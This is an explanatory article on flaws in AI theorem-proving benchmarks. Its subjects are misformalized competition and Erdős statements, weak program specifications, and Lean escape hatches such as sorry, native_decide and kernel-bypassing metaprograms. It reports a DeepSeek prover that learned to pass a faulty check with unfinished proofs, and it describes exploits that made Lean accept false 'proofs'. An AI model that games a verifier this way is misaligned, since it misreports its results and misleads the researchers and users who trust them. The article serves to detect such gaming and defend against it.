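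Corrections can also introduce mistakes. The printed Lean statement in version 2c gives the wrong answer choices for a logarithm problem. It lists 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32, but the problem's choices include 0, 1, 2 and log₂ 5. The theorem is still true because the correct answer, 2, is in both lists.

### IMO problems that lost their difficulty

In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) found at least three faulty IMO statements in miniF2F when they compared it with 360 hand-checked olympiad problems.

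IMO 1981 Problem 6 defines a function f by three rules, including f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y)), and asks for f(4, 1981). The rules give f(3, y) = 2^(y+3) − 3, so f(4, y + 1) = 2^(f(4, y)+3) − 3. The miniF2F theorem states only this recurrence. A contestant also had to start from f(4, 0) = 13 and apply the recurrence 1,981 times, which gives a tower of 1,984 twos, minus 3. The omitted step is a short induction once the pattern is known, but the theorem also gives away the recurrence, which the contestant had to discover.

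IMO 1983 Problem 6 requires proving an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determining when equality holds. The Lean version leaves out the second part. When Ospanov and colleagues restored it, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B could no longer solve the problem.

The English and Lean statements of IMO 1962 Problem 2 contain different inequalities, both of which circulate as versions of the problem. The Lean statement uses √(3 − x) − √(x + 1), while the English has a further square root around the whole difference. The Lean theorem also establishes only that every solution lies in a certain interval, whereas "Determine all real numbers" also requires proving that every point of the interval is a solution.

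### Easier, unprovable or merely different

The effect of a misformalized statement on a score depends on how the error changed the problem. If the statement became easier or vacuous, a prover can get credit without solving the intended problem. An unprovable statement lowers the maximum score. With 13 unprovable statements among 244, a prover with sound proofs could solve at most 231, or 94.7%. If the error produced a different problem of similar difficulty, the score may hardly change, but the prover has solved a different problem from the one the benchmark describes.

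The Google DeepMind collection has one of the few breakdowns of misformalized statements by effect. Its maintainers released a fixed test set of 100 solved problems and supporting statements, then audited all of it and found 14 unfaithful statements, which they treat as a minimum. Three were weaker than intended, 4 were unprovable, and 7 had a different meaning but were no easier. The best prover, Claude Opus 5 with access to Lean tools, proved 68 of the 100. Dropping the 7 weakened or unprovable statements would put its score between 70% and 73%, depending on how many of the weakened ones it had proved. The errors therefore made it look slightly worse than it was, the opposite of their effect on miniF2F.

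Errors can also hide differences between provers. On the 45 miniF2F test problems that Ospanov and colleagues classed as excessively simplified, Goedel-Prover-SFT and Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B each solved 33. On the repaired problems in version 2s, Goedel-Prover-SFT solved 13 and Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B solved 24.

Other benchmarks have similar defects, though their extent is harder to measure. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* applied automatic checks to 13 versions of five benchmarks (miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench). A typical check looks for a risky pattern such as a division, tries to prove that the denominator cannot be zero, and reports the statement if the proof fails. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, the program also proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample. Many statements appear in several versions,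 so these totals are not error rates. The audit does not include PutnamBench, a widely used set of university competition problems.

An example from ProverBench is unprovable for two reasons. It claims that the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u is meant to be y − 2x. The source swaps x and u, and the Lean statement never defines u. The values x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0 satisfy the first equation, but they turn the conclusion into 0 = 1.

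Auditors also make mistakes. The same paper gives a linear algebra exercise from ProofNet as its example of a missing hypothesis, because the Lean version omits the condition that a vector space V is finite-dimensional. The exercise is to show that some subspace meets the null space of a linear map only at zero and has the same image under the map as V. Any complement of the null space works, and the axiom of choice, which is among Lean's standard axioms, implies that every subspace has a complement in any dimension. The Lean statement is therefore true, though more general than the textbook's.

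Language models can misjudge faithfulness too. Ospanov and colleagues used an automated judge that turned Lean statements back into English and compared the results with the originals. For one translation system, the judge approved 97.5% of the test statements, while Lean experts approved 62.7%. The models that later audited the Annals statements had the full paper and could test the Lean code, which probably helped as much as their greater ability.

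### How much of the reported progress was real

The original scores were too high, but the progress across the five provers in the table remains after the statements are corrected. The provers rank in the same order on every version, and the gap between the weakest and the strongest is 32 points on the original, 33 on 2s and 34 on 2c.

Scores near 100% are harder to interpret. *Formal Conjectures* describes miniF2F as routinely solved at over 99%. Valid proofs can reach at most 94.7% on the original test statements that Ospanov and colleagues examined, so a score above 99% must refer to a corrected version or rest on invalid proofs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* names five versions in common use and notes that papers often don't specify which one they used.

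Corrections also tend to raise scores. An unprovable statement lowers a prover's score and appears among the failures, which developers are likely to examine. When Lin and colleagues had people check a sample of the unsolved problems in an earlier Lean dataset, over 80% turned out to be misformalized. A statement that is too easy appears among the successes, which developers have little reason to check. Kimina-Prover's developers, for example, repaired five unprovable miniF2F statements, but Lin and colleagues, who tested on that repaired version, still listed the three IMO problems above as faulty.

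A near-perfect miniF2F score is therefore good evidence that a prover can solve most competition problems as stated in Lean, but much weaker evidence that it can solve the original IMO problems. The two strongest provers in the table solved only about half as many IMO problems on version 2c as on the original version. Both are small open models, though, and the drop may not carry over to the systems that score above 99%.

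Statements that were audited before any prover was tested on them give better evidence of recent progress. By 2 October 2026, provers had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 Annals theorems, less than seven weeks after the set went live on a public leaderboard. Informal proofs of all 50 already existed, and the leaderboard did not control how much human help or computing power each entrant used.

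## Wrong or missing specifications in open problems and verified software

Benchmark problems usually have known answers, so an auditor can notice when a prover has solved something easier. When a prover quickly settles the formal statement of an open conjecture, mathematicians have no known answer to compare it with and must work out whether the conjecture was easy or the statement was wrong. Developers of verified software face the same difficulty, since the specification is often the only exact description of what the program should do.

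### An Erdős problem in two versions

Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave Problem 124 to Aristotle, a Lean prover built by Harmonic, and Aristotle returned a proof.

The problem concerns finite sets of whole numbers d, called bases, each at least 3, for which the sum of 1/(d − 1) is at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Erdős asked whether you can write every sufficiently large integer by adding distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7, and likewise for any other qualifying set.

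The question has two versions, and Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page from the documentation of its conjecture collection, gives both in Lean. Without the type annotations, they are:

```
-- the version that Aristotle proved
∀ D, (∀ d ∈ D, 3 ≤ d) → 1 ≤ ∑ d ∈ D, (d - 1)⁻¹ →
  ∀ᶠ n in atTop, n ∈ ∑ d ∈ D, sumsOfDistinctPowers d 0

-- the version from 1996
∀ k ≠ 0, ∀ D, (∀ d ∈ D, 3 ≤ d) → 1 ≤ ∑ d ∈ D, (d - 1)⁻¹ → D.gcd id = 1 →
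  ∀ᶠ n in atTop, n ∈ ∑ d ∈ D, sumsOfDistinctPowers d k
```

`∀ᶠ n in atTop` means "for all sufficiently large n", and `sumsOfDistinctPowers d k` is the set of sums of distinct powers of d with exponent k or higher. In the first version k is 0, so every base can contribute a 1 (its zeroth power). In the second, k is at least 1, which excludes the 1s. That version also needs the bases to have no common factor, since sums of multiples of 3, for example, can never equal a number like 100.

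Including the 1s makes the problem easy. Suppose all the powers of all the bases are listed in order of size, and let x be any one of them. For each base d, the powers of d smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). By the condition on the reciprocals, these bounds add up to at least x − 1 over all the bases. Each term in the list is therefore at most one more than the sum of the terms before it, so by Brown's criterion every positive integer is a sum of distinct terms.

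The argument fails without the 1s. For bases 3, 4 and 7 with k = 1, the same estimate gives only x − 4, which leaves gaps that the criterion doesn't cover.

Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked the Lean community's chat on 30 November whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm the statement. Bloom checked it about two and a half hours later. He wrote that the proof was correct and settled a question Erdős had asked in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997. But the proof did not appear to address the harder version, which Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had asked in their original 1996 paper. Bloom wondered whether Erdős had miswritten the problem in 1997, but called this pure speculation.

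According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement also included an unintended extra hypothesis at first. This did not matter, because Aristotle's proof never used it. The gap that mattered was in the printed source, so comparing the Lean with the English would not have revealed it. Bloom found it because he knew the earlier paper.

### Which conjecture a proof settles

In addition to the case of Problem 124, John Baez, a mathematical physicist, reported that Aristotle found a trivial proof of Problem 480 by exploiting an error in the formalization.

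Problem 728 was vague. The question is how large k = a + b − n can be if a!·b! divides n!·k!. Read literally, it has a trivial answer, because setting b = n gives k = a and makes the two products equal, so k can be as large as you like. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a write-up of a proof by Aristotle, suggests excluding such cases by requiring a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n for some ε > 0, which is a sensible reading but not the only possible one. The construction in the proof meets a much stronger condition, since it keeps both a and b close to n/2.

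The best accounting of such cases concerns AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model works with Lean's feedback. Its developers ran it on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had formalized by then, and it resolved nine, spread over seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, went through what those nine results settled:

| Problem | What the system settled | Status of the problem |
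|---|---|---|
| 125, 152, 846 | The problem itself | Solved |
| 26 | A weaker variant, which it disproved, so the original is false too | Solved |
| 741 | Two of three readings of the word "density" in one part | Marked solved, with one reading still open |
| 12 | Two of three parts | Open |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős also posed | Open |

Four of the seven problems were unambiguously resolved. The answer to Problem 741 depends on the definition of density. The system disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the version with lower density remains open.

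Problem 138 concerns W(k), the smallest N such that any colouring of the numbers from 1 to N in two colours contains k equally spaced numbers of one colour. The main conjecture is that W(k)^(1/k) grows without limit. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) proved a weaker variant, that W(k)/2^k grows without limit, which does not imply the main conjecture. For example, if W(k) were equal to k·2^k, W(k)/2^k would equal k and grow without limit, but W(k)^(1/k) would approach 2. Moalla and colleagues label their result a variant, and it would be wrong to report that AI had solved Problem 138.

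Their system attempted 236 targets that the Google DeepMind collection listed as open. It settled eight and found several misformalizations by disproving the statements as written. One was the Poincaré conjecture, whose Lean version lacked a hypothesis. The short disproofs were a useful warning because people are likely to recheck the statement when a famous conjecture is disproved, but a short proof of an obscure one may attract less suspicion.

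A prize problem can leave a similar gap even when nobody has made a mistake. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, gives four alternatives, and a proof of any one wins the prize. Two say that flows with no outside force always stay smooth. The other two say that some flow breaks down, and they allow an outside force. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI announced a proof of the two breakdown alternatives for a forced flow. This answers the official question but leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. OpenAI used the Lean statement already in the collection, almost unchanged, so its own search could not shape the specification.

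Adamczewski and Bloom took a similar precaution for their benchmark of 68 open Erdős conjectures. For each problem, Bloom chose the version that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest one. Fifty of the statements came from the Google DeepMind collection and 18 from an automatic formalization pipeline, and Bloom reviewed all 18. In the standard runs, GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 and four other models resolved none. Across further attempts with larger budgets, Astra resolved five in total. Bloom then wrote an informal explanation of each of the five solutions, which would expose a proof that depended on a faulty statement. This work makes the 3% success rate in the standard runs more believable than a higher rate on unreviewed statements.

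### What lean-zip proved and what crashed it

zlib is a widely used library for compressing data. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of it in Lean, and proved it correct without human help, according to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. With shortened names, one of the main theorems has this form:

```
data.size < 2^30 → decompress (compress data level) = ok data
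```

In words, if the data are smaller than a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed version succeeds and returns the original, whatever the compression level.

This is a strong guarantee against lost data, but on its own it doesn't require any compression, since it would still hold if both functions returned their input unchanged. Other proofs in the project cover the compressed format and its checksum. The theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip has compressed, whereas an attacker can send any file.

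In April 2026 the blogger fuzzed the program, running it on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent running the tests, a version of Claude, would not give up on code it knew had been verified. Sixteen fuzzers executed the code 105,823,818 times over about 19 hours. They found four inputs that crashed it, and from these the blogger identified two faults.

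The first was a denial of service in the ZIP archive reader. A ZIP file's header records the size of each compressed item, and lean-zip tried to allocate that many bytes without checking the number against the file's size. A 156-byte file whose header gives a size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` tool checks for this. The agents had proved nothing about the archive reader, so no specification ruled out the crash.

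The second fault was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. But 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the total comes out as 23 instead of 2⁶⁴ + 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. This is a heap buffer overflow, which overwrites neighbouring memory and can sometimes let an attacker take control of a program.

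A second 156-byte ZIP file, with the largest possible number in its size field, triggered it. The fault affected every version of Lean up to the nightly build of 11 April 2026, and a proposed fix was awaiting approval when the blogger updated the post.

The same unchecked number leads to both crashes. A size check in the archive reader would have stopped both ZIP files, but the overflow would have remained in the runtime, where the blogger could trigger it with a five-line Lean program unrelated to compression. The theorem is still true, but it describes the mathematical functions defined in lean-zip's Lean code, and the program people run also contains the runtime.

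The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's Lean code, which the blogger considers the more remarkable result. This is weaker evidence for the proofs than it seems, because Lean code is largely memory-safe even without proofs, and the experiment included no unverified Lean program for comparison. The fuzzers also looked for crashes and memory errors, so they could have missed wrong answers that caused no crash. A 2011 study of C compilers by Yang and colleagues, which the blogger cites, provides better evidence. It found no bugs in the CompCert compiler's verified optimization passes but found some in its unverified front end.

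### Specifications that a useless program satisfies

lean-zip had no specification for a part of the program that nobody had tried to verify. A specification can also be too weak. This is a particular risk when a language model writes both the program and its specification, because the verifier then checks only that the two agree.

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus does a similar job for programs in Rust. In both, the programmer writes conditions next to the code, and an automatic solver tries to prove them. A `requires` condition must hold when the function starts, and an `ensures` condition must hold when it finishes. Here is a sorting method in Dafny:

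```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{ b := []; }
```

The `ensures` line requires the output to be in order. The method ignores its input and returns an empty list, which is in order, so the verifier accepts it. Each extra condition rules out some wrong programs. For the input [3, 1, 1]:

| Conditions on the output | A wrong output that still passes |
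|---|---|
| It is in order | [] |
| It also has the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| It also contains the same values, ignoring repeats | [1, 3, 3] |
| Each value also appears the same number of times | None |

The last condition requires the output to be a permutation of the input, which Dafny can express in one line as `ensures multiset(a) == multiset(b)`. With this condition, only [1, 1, 3] satisfies the specification. Readers can easily miss that the condition is missing because they take "sorted" to imply that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

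A specification can also be vacuous. If the author adds `requires |a| < 0`, which only a list of negative length could satisfy, the verifier will accept any body and any `ensures` condition. The fault shows up only when another verified method calls `Sort`, because the caller must prove the requirement.

Weak specifications appear in careful work too. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translated production cryptographic code into Lean and used AI provers on the resulting theorems. One function sets how far to shrink a problem in each round of a cryptographic test, within three limits: a fixed maximum, the distance to the final size, and the distance to the next input.

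An AI prover called Aleph proved one theorem for the first limit and one for the second. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy both theorems, but the test would never make progress with it. The paper gives no theorem for the third limit. The theorem about the final size is also narrower than its English description. It covers only the case with no next input and assumes that the function returned normally, so a function that always crashed would satisfy it.

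The Rust code does take the smallest of the three limits, as it should, and Klaus and colleagues claim only that the two bounds are necessary, not that they are sufficient. For another function they used a much stronger specification, which a function that always returns zero could not satisfy, and proved that the output equals a mathematical definition from a separate library. The AI provers needed the researchers' direction to complete this proof. Two AI-proved theorems are too few to show a trend, but they do suggest a hazard. If developers reward a system for the number of theorems it proves about its code, the easiest way to raise the count is to use weak specifications.

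### Ways to test a specification

One way to test a specification is to prove known consequences from it. For the sorting method, the verifier should be able to prove from the specification alone that sorting [3, 1, 1] gives [1, 1, 3]. It can't if the specification requires only that the output be in order. The test theorems in the Google DeepMind collection work the same way. Such tests miss whatever the author did not think to test. They would also have missed the trouble with Problem 124, where the definitions were right and the easy version was a true statement about them.

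You can also try to prove the negation, as Moalla and colleagues' system did. This can expose a false statement, but not one that is true and too weak. A failed attempt means little if the prover was not strong enough to find the disproof. Similarly, you can test a program's specification by writing a deliberately wrong program and checking whether the verifier accepts it. A program that always returns the empty list would have exposed the flaw in the first sorting specification, but exposing the flaw in the third would have required the tester to think of repeated values.

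A third check is to show that something satisfies the hypotheses, which in Lean means proving that an example exists. The theorem about odd perfect numbers with the mistyped condition n < 1 fails this check immediately. The first of the check's two weaknesses is that one trivial example is enough to pass it. If the typo had been n < 3, the number 1 would have satisfied the condition, and the theorem would still have been worthless.

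The second weakness is that the check can require solving the problem. Finding an odd perfect number above 1 would disprove the conjecture, so the tester has to leave out the condition "perfect" and check only "odd" and "above 1".

A more demanding check is to prove that the specification is equivalent to a second formulation. For sorting, one might prove that a list meets the specification exactly when it equals the output of a simple, slow sorting program. A failed proof can reveal that the two formulations differ, as it would for the readings of "density" in Problem 741, which have different answers. The method misses any mistake that both formulations share, and shared mistakes are likely if the same person or model wrote both. Klaus and colleagues also found that it takes a lot of work.

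All these methods compare formal statements with other formal statements or with hand-picked examples. An expert who reads the specification can compare it with what people want, which is how Bloom caught the gap in Problem 124. But experts also overlook mistakes, and the later audits of the *Annals* theorems found some that ten months of human review had missed.

Reading is also slow, which encourages people to pick subjects where it matters less. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of 492 conjectures about integer sequences that a Gemini-based agent formalized, relies partly on its subject matter for accuracy. Its conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, with few long chains of definitions in which errors can hide. This plausibly reduces translation errors, but it doesn't help when the source itself omits a condition, as in Problem 124, which is also about whole numbers.

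## Escape hatches in proof assistants

Lean has several features, known as escape hatches, that can make a file look finished even though the kernel never checked a full proof of the theorem. Reading the theorem's statement carefully won't reveal this. These features all have legitimate uses, and most leave a trace that a person can find, but a harness that looks for the wrong trace will count the result as a proof.

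### What the hatches are for

The most common hatch is `sorry`. Mathematicians use it to plan a proof: they state the lemmas they expect to need, put `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof, and have Lean check that the lemmas together imply the theorem before anyone proves them. AI developers use it in the same way. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) produced training data by having one language model draft proofs as lists of unproved steps and a smaller one fill in each `sorry`. Isabelle also has a `sorry`, and Rocq's equivalent is `Admitted`.

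The axiom that stands in for each `sorry`, called `sorryAx`, implies any statement. Mario Carneiro remarked, answering Voss (2025) in *Trusting native_decide*, that this makes Lean's list of axioms inconsistent by design. Users can also add their own axioms, for example to see what follows from the Riemann hypothesis or to use a published theorem that nobody has formalized yet. Lean does not check whether a new axiom is true or whether it contradicts the others.

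Another escape hatch comes from metaprograms, such as tactics, which run while Lean compiles a file. They can save authors from writing routine lemmas by hand by adding theorems to the environment, Lean's record of everything declared so far. The kernel normally checks each addition, but metaprograms can use Lean's internals to skip that check, as the code Limperg posted in 2023 did. Lean also has a debugging option that turns the kernel check off.

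### Trusting the compiler

`native_decide` exists for speed. The `decide` tactic, which proved 3 = 2 · 1 + 1 in the first example, runs a decision procedure step by step in the kernel. `native_decide` compiles the procedure to machine code, runs it, and adds an axiom stating that the answer is correct. The Lean developer Henrik Böving, replying to GasStationManager (2025) in *Automated verification of native_decide*, put the gain at several orders of magnitude. His example was checking a certificate that a logical formula has no solution, which can be hundreds of megabytes long and would be hard to process in the kernel.

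The proof then depends on the compiler and on any replacement implementations the procedure uses. Lean lets a programmer prove theorems about a simple, slow definition and attach a faster version, written in Lean or C, for the compiler to run. Lean doesn't check that the two agree. An ordinary proof is unaffected, because the kernel uses the simple definition, but `native_decide` runs the faster version. If the two give different answers, Lean can prove both and derive a contradiction. In the same exchange with Voss, Carneiro called the compiler "unsound by design" and wanted Lean to track which replacements a proof relies on, much as `#print axioms` tracks axioms.

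Mathlib does not accept proofs that use `native_decide`, but AI provers use it quite often. GasStationManager found it in 11 of Kimina-Prover's published miniF2F solutions. In one that GasStationManager examined more closely, `native_decide` only counted the members of a small set. GasStationManager later built an AI agent that replaces each use with an ordinary proof and tried it on Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 IMO and a few of Kimina-Prover's. Every replacement eventually succeeded, which is good evidence that those proofs did not exploit `native_decide`.

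Kim Morrison, another Lean developer, thought that AI companies should turn `native_decide` off by default. Mirek Olšák argued that Lean should eventually trust `native_decide`, since the kernel can't compete with compiled code, and suggested proving the compiler correct. Böving replied that the developers did not want to repair such proofs every time they changed the compiler. In July 2025, replying to Rute (2025) in *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, Cameron Zwarich said he wanted a plan to fix all the known faults, starting with those that models training on Mathlib were most likely to hit.

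In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits showed that unknown faults remained by publishing a file of a few lines for which Lean 4.33.1 displayed blue ticks beside Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the cause was a function that extracts a slice of text. If the slice starts at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition returns empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The ordinary evaluator therefore proved that the slice was empty, while `native_decide` proved that it was not. Any theorem follows from that contradiction.

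Trail of Bits found the mismatch while testing a new code-review procedure with GPT-5.6. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The developers merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days later. The firm stressed that the kernel was not at fault. `#print axioms` listed the three standard axioms and a fourth that came from `native_decide`, so anyone who read the list would have had reason to doubt the proof.

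### How unfinished proofs passed DeepSeek's check

On 30 April 2025, Jiang (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, told the Lean community's chat about a new record on PutnamBench. A 671-billion-parameter prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek had solved 49 of the 658 problems. Ren and colleagues were surprised to find that their 7-billion-parameter model had solved 13 problems that the large one had not, which brought the total to 62. They attributed this to a skill the small model had picked up in reinforcement learning. It often restated finite problems in terms of cardinals, which measure the sizes of sets, including infinite ones. An appendix gave two such proofs.

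The next day Wang Jingting, who had been trying out the small model, noticed that both proofs used a tactic called `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance. `apply?` searches the library for theorems that would finish the current step and prints suggestions. If none of them works, it fills the gap with `sorry`, and Lean normally warns that the proof is incomplete.

One of the proofs was for Problem A4 of the 2005 Putnam competition. An n × n table contains only 1s and −1s, and any two of its rows are orthogonal, meaning their entry-by-entry products add up to 0. The problem is to show that if some a rows and b columns have only 1s where they cross, then ab ≤ n. The model's proof rewrites ab and n as cardinals, leaves the inequality between them to `apply?`, and converts back. It never uses orthogonality, and the claim is false without it. For example, a 2 × 2 table of 1s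 has ab = 4 and n = 2.

Marco Dos Santos ran this proof through the Kimina Lean Server, a proof-checking service, and found that it depended on `sorry`. Pietro Monticone tested both appendix proofs in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and confirmed that they were incomplete. Auguste Poiroux checked all of DeepSeek's published miniF2F proofs and at first found nothing wrong, because his tool relied on the same Lean messages that had misled DeepSeek. Monticone then pointed out that one of the miniF2F proofs also contained an unfinished `apply?`.

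That theorem is true. If n non-negative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least n. The proof uses a lemma that the average of m numbers is at least their product raised to the power 1/m. Thomas Zhu noticed that the Lean version computes 1/m in the natural numbers, which rounds down. For m = 2 the power is 0, which makes the lemma a claim that the average of any two numbers is at least 1. This is false for two zeros, so the step that `apply?` appeared to finish had no proof.

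Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, summed up the diagnosis on 5 May. Lean sorts types into universes, or levels, to avoid paradoxes, and converting to cardinals can introduce a level that doesn't appear in the theorem's statement. When a proof in Lean 4.9.0 combined this with an unfinished `apply?`, Lean gave no warning about `sorry`, left the theorem out of the environment and never sent it to the kernel. DeepSeek apparently relied on a program that feeds code to Lean and returns the messages, so a theorem that Lean silently dropped looked like a success. This is the same kind of mistake as the invented harness that treats a timeout without an error message as a proof.

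Newer versions of Lean had already fixed the fault, though Rute did not know whether anyone had been aware of it.

Rute first described the case as an AI finding a soundness bug. Patrick Massot objected that a soundness bug is a bug in the kernel, and this proof never reached the kernel. He thought the main fault was that the pipeline didn't check whether the kernel had accepted anything, and Rute dropped the term. Rute's group had already seen a simpler case with its own prover, Graph2Tac, which found an axiom of False that the group had not thought to check for.

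Rute also wondered why the model hadn't used `apply?` everywhere if the tactic could close any goal. Deming Xu found it in only one of the published miniF2F solutions. The universe condition may explain this, since Lean 4.9.0 did give the usual warning for a bare `apply?`. Zhu thought the model only had to write the tactic once for training to reinforce it.

Zhu suggested that `apply?` should stop closing goals it cannot prove, for the sake of people as well as models. Massot did not want to make Lean less pleasant for people because of AI agents. Eric Wieser explained that the current behaviour spares users an "unsolved goals" error on the step they are working on.

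The bad miniF2F proof was in the validation set, so the validation score was off by one problem in 244 and the headline test score of 88.9% did not change. The PutnamBench score is harder to settle. InfoQ (2025) reported a warning from Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, that the PutnamBench proofs might be nonsense. George Tsoukalas, who runs the leaderboard, had received the proofs by 5 May and began checking them one at a time.

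The later Goedel-Prover-V2 paper by Lin and colleagues credits DeepSeek with 47 problems instead of 49. The two appendix proofs can't explain the difference, because they came from the small model and the 49 were the large model's. The July 2025 version of DeepSeek's paper still gives 49 and 62 in its main text, and it keeps the passage about the small model's skill. There is little reason to trust the figure of 62.

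The paper's own results contained a hint of the problem. When the two models wrote proofs directly, without first reasoning in words, the small model solved 23 PutnamBench problems and the large one solved 16. On ProofNet, the other university-level benchmark, the large model did better, solving 31.2% of problems against the small model's 24.7%.

### The same exploit in a tree search

The small model continued the same behavior after Lean had fixed the fault. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) tested it in August 2026 with Lean 4.15.0, comparing plain sampling, which makes a fixed number of independent attempts, with a Monte Carlo tree search. Their search drafts plans of intermediate steps, tries complete proofs based on each plan, and makes more attempts at plans that score well. Part of the score is the share of attempts that pass Lean's check.

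They then ran `#print axioms` on every accepted proof and discarded those that depended on `sorryAx`. The table shows how many of the 659 PutnamBench problems the DeepSeek model appeared to solve before and after this audit.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Before audit | After audit | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
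| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

With plain sampling, four times as many attempts produced one more real solution and four more false ones. The tree search found more of both kinds, and at 128 attempts its share of false solutions was about the same as plain sampling's. Each result comes from a single run, and Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the false proofs to the search. Their scoring could still make the problem worse, because a false proof that passes the check raises the score of its plan, which leads the search to try that plan more often.

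The two other provers they tested produced no such proofs on any benchmark, and the DeepSeek model produced none on miniF2F's test set or on two sets of physics problems. This is what one would expect if the model learned the exploit from training with a faulty check, but a comparison of three models can't rule out other causes. Vamshi and Yang credit DeepSeek's own report with documenting the exploit.

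In May 2025 Poiroux wrote that the incident would not have happened if DeepSeek had used Lean 4.15.0. That version did keep the unfinished theorems in the environment and record their dependence on `sorryAx`. But Vamshi and Yang's first check seems to have searched the source text for the word `sorry`, which `apply?` doesn't put there. They conclude that search-based provers need "kernel-level" auditing, though their audit only reads the axioms that Lean has recorded and does not run the kernel again.

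An audit after training corrects the score but doesn't remove the model's learned habit of exploiting the verifier. After the DeepSeek case, GasStationManager urged developers to use the safest available check during training, because repairs are expensive once the computing power has been used. As a compromise, Rute proposed using a fast check in the training loop, rechecking periodically with a stricter one, and applying the strictest check to every published result.

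### From word filters to a separate judge

The easiest defence is to search the submitted text for words such as `sorry`, `axiom` and `native_decide`. This assumes that the list is complete and that every escape hatch leaves a listed word in the text. `apply?` is one exception, and Rute gave another, an exploit that calls the function underneath `native_decide` without mentioning the tactic. A text filter is still useful for catching things that are hard to see after compilation, such as replaced implementations.

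`#print axioms` examines the finished theorem, so it exposes a hidden `sorry`, an added axiom or a use of `native_decide` however the author wrote it. Its output is reliable only if the kernel checked the theorem and nothing in the file tampered with Lean's records. For DeepSeek's bad proofs in Lean 4.9.0, the command would have returned an error that the theorem did not exist, and a script that searched the output only for `sorryAx` would have missed it. While investigating one of those proofs, Zhu found a separate fault in a test release of Lean 4.19, where the command listed no axioms for some unfinished theorems.

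Replaying a compiled proof through the kernel can detect tampering. When Lean compiles a file, it saves the definitions and proof terms in a compiled file. lean4checker sends every declaration in that file to the kernel again in a fresh environment, without running the author's metaprograms. It rejects an invalid theorem that entered Lean's records without a kernel check. By default, it trusts imported files and assumes that the compiled file contains well-formed data. It also doesn't check whether any expected theorems are missing, so it would have passed DeepSeek's file, which didn't contain the bad theorem.

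GasStationManager's tool *SafeVerify* supplies that list. It takes two compiled files, a target that states the theorems with `sorry` in place of proofs and a submission that is supposed to prove them. It then works in this order:

1. It replays both files through the kernel.
2. It checks that every theorem in the target appears in the submission under the same name and with the same statement.
3. It checks that the definitions match, except for those the target left unfinished.
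4. It rejects any axiom beyond the standard three, which rules out `native_decide`.

Compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary code, so the documentation advises users to compile submissions in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access. PutnamBench has used SafeVerify to check some of its leaderboard entries.

*LeanParanoia* is for cases where nobody has written a target file. Given a theorem's name, it checks separately for `sorry`, extra axioms, replaced implementations, unsafe code and suspicious source text, then runs a replay. Because it has no target file to compare the theorem with, it relies on these checks covering every trick and on the theorem stating what it should. Its documentation warns that it can't guarantee soundness and recommends a tool with a separate target file for critical proofs.

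Hanson (2026) posted another short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem on 4 January 2026, in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*. It passed both lean4checker and SafeVerify, and `#print axioms` listed only `propext`, one of Lean's three standard axioms. The file contains a metaprogram that puts a malformed value where Lean expects a natural number and hands it to the kernel inside a definition. The kernel passes large numbers to a fast arithmetic library instead of counting up from zero. This code gave contradictory answers when it compared the malformed value with an ordinary number.

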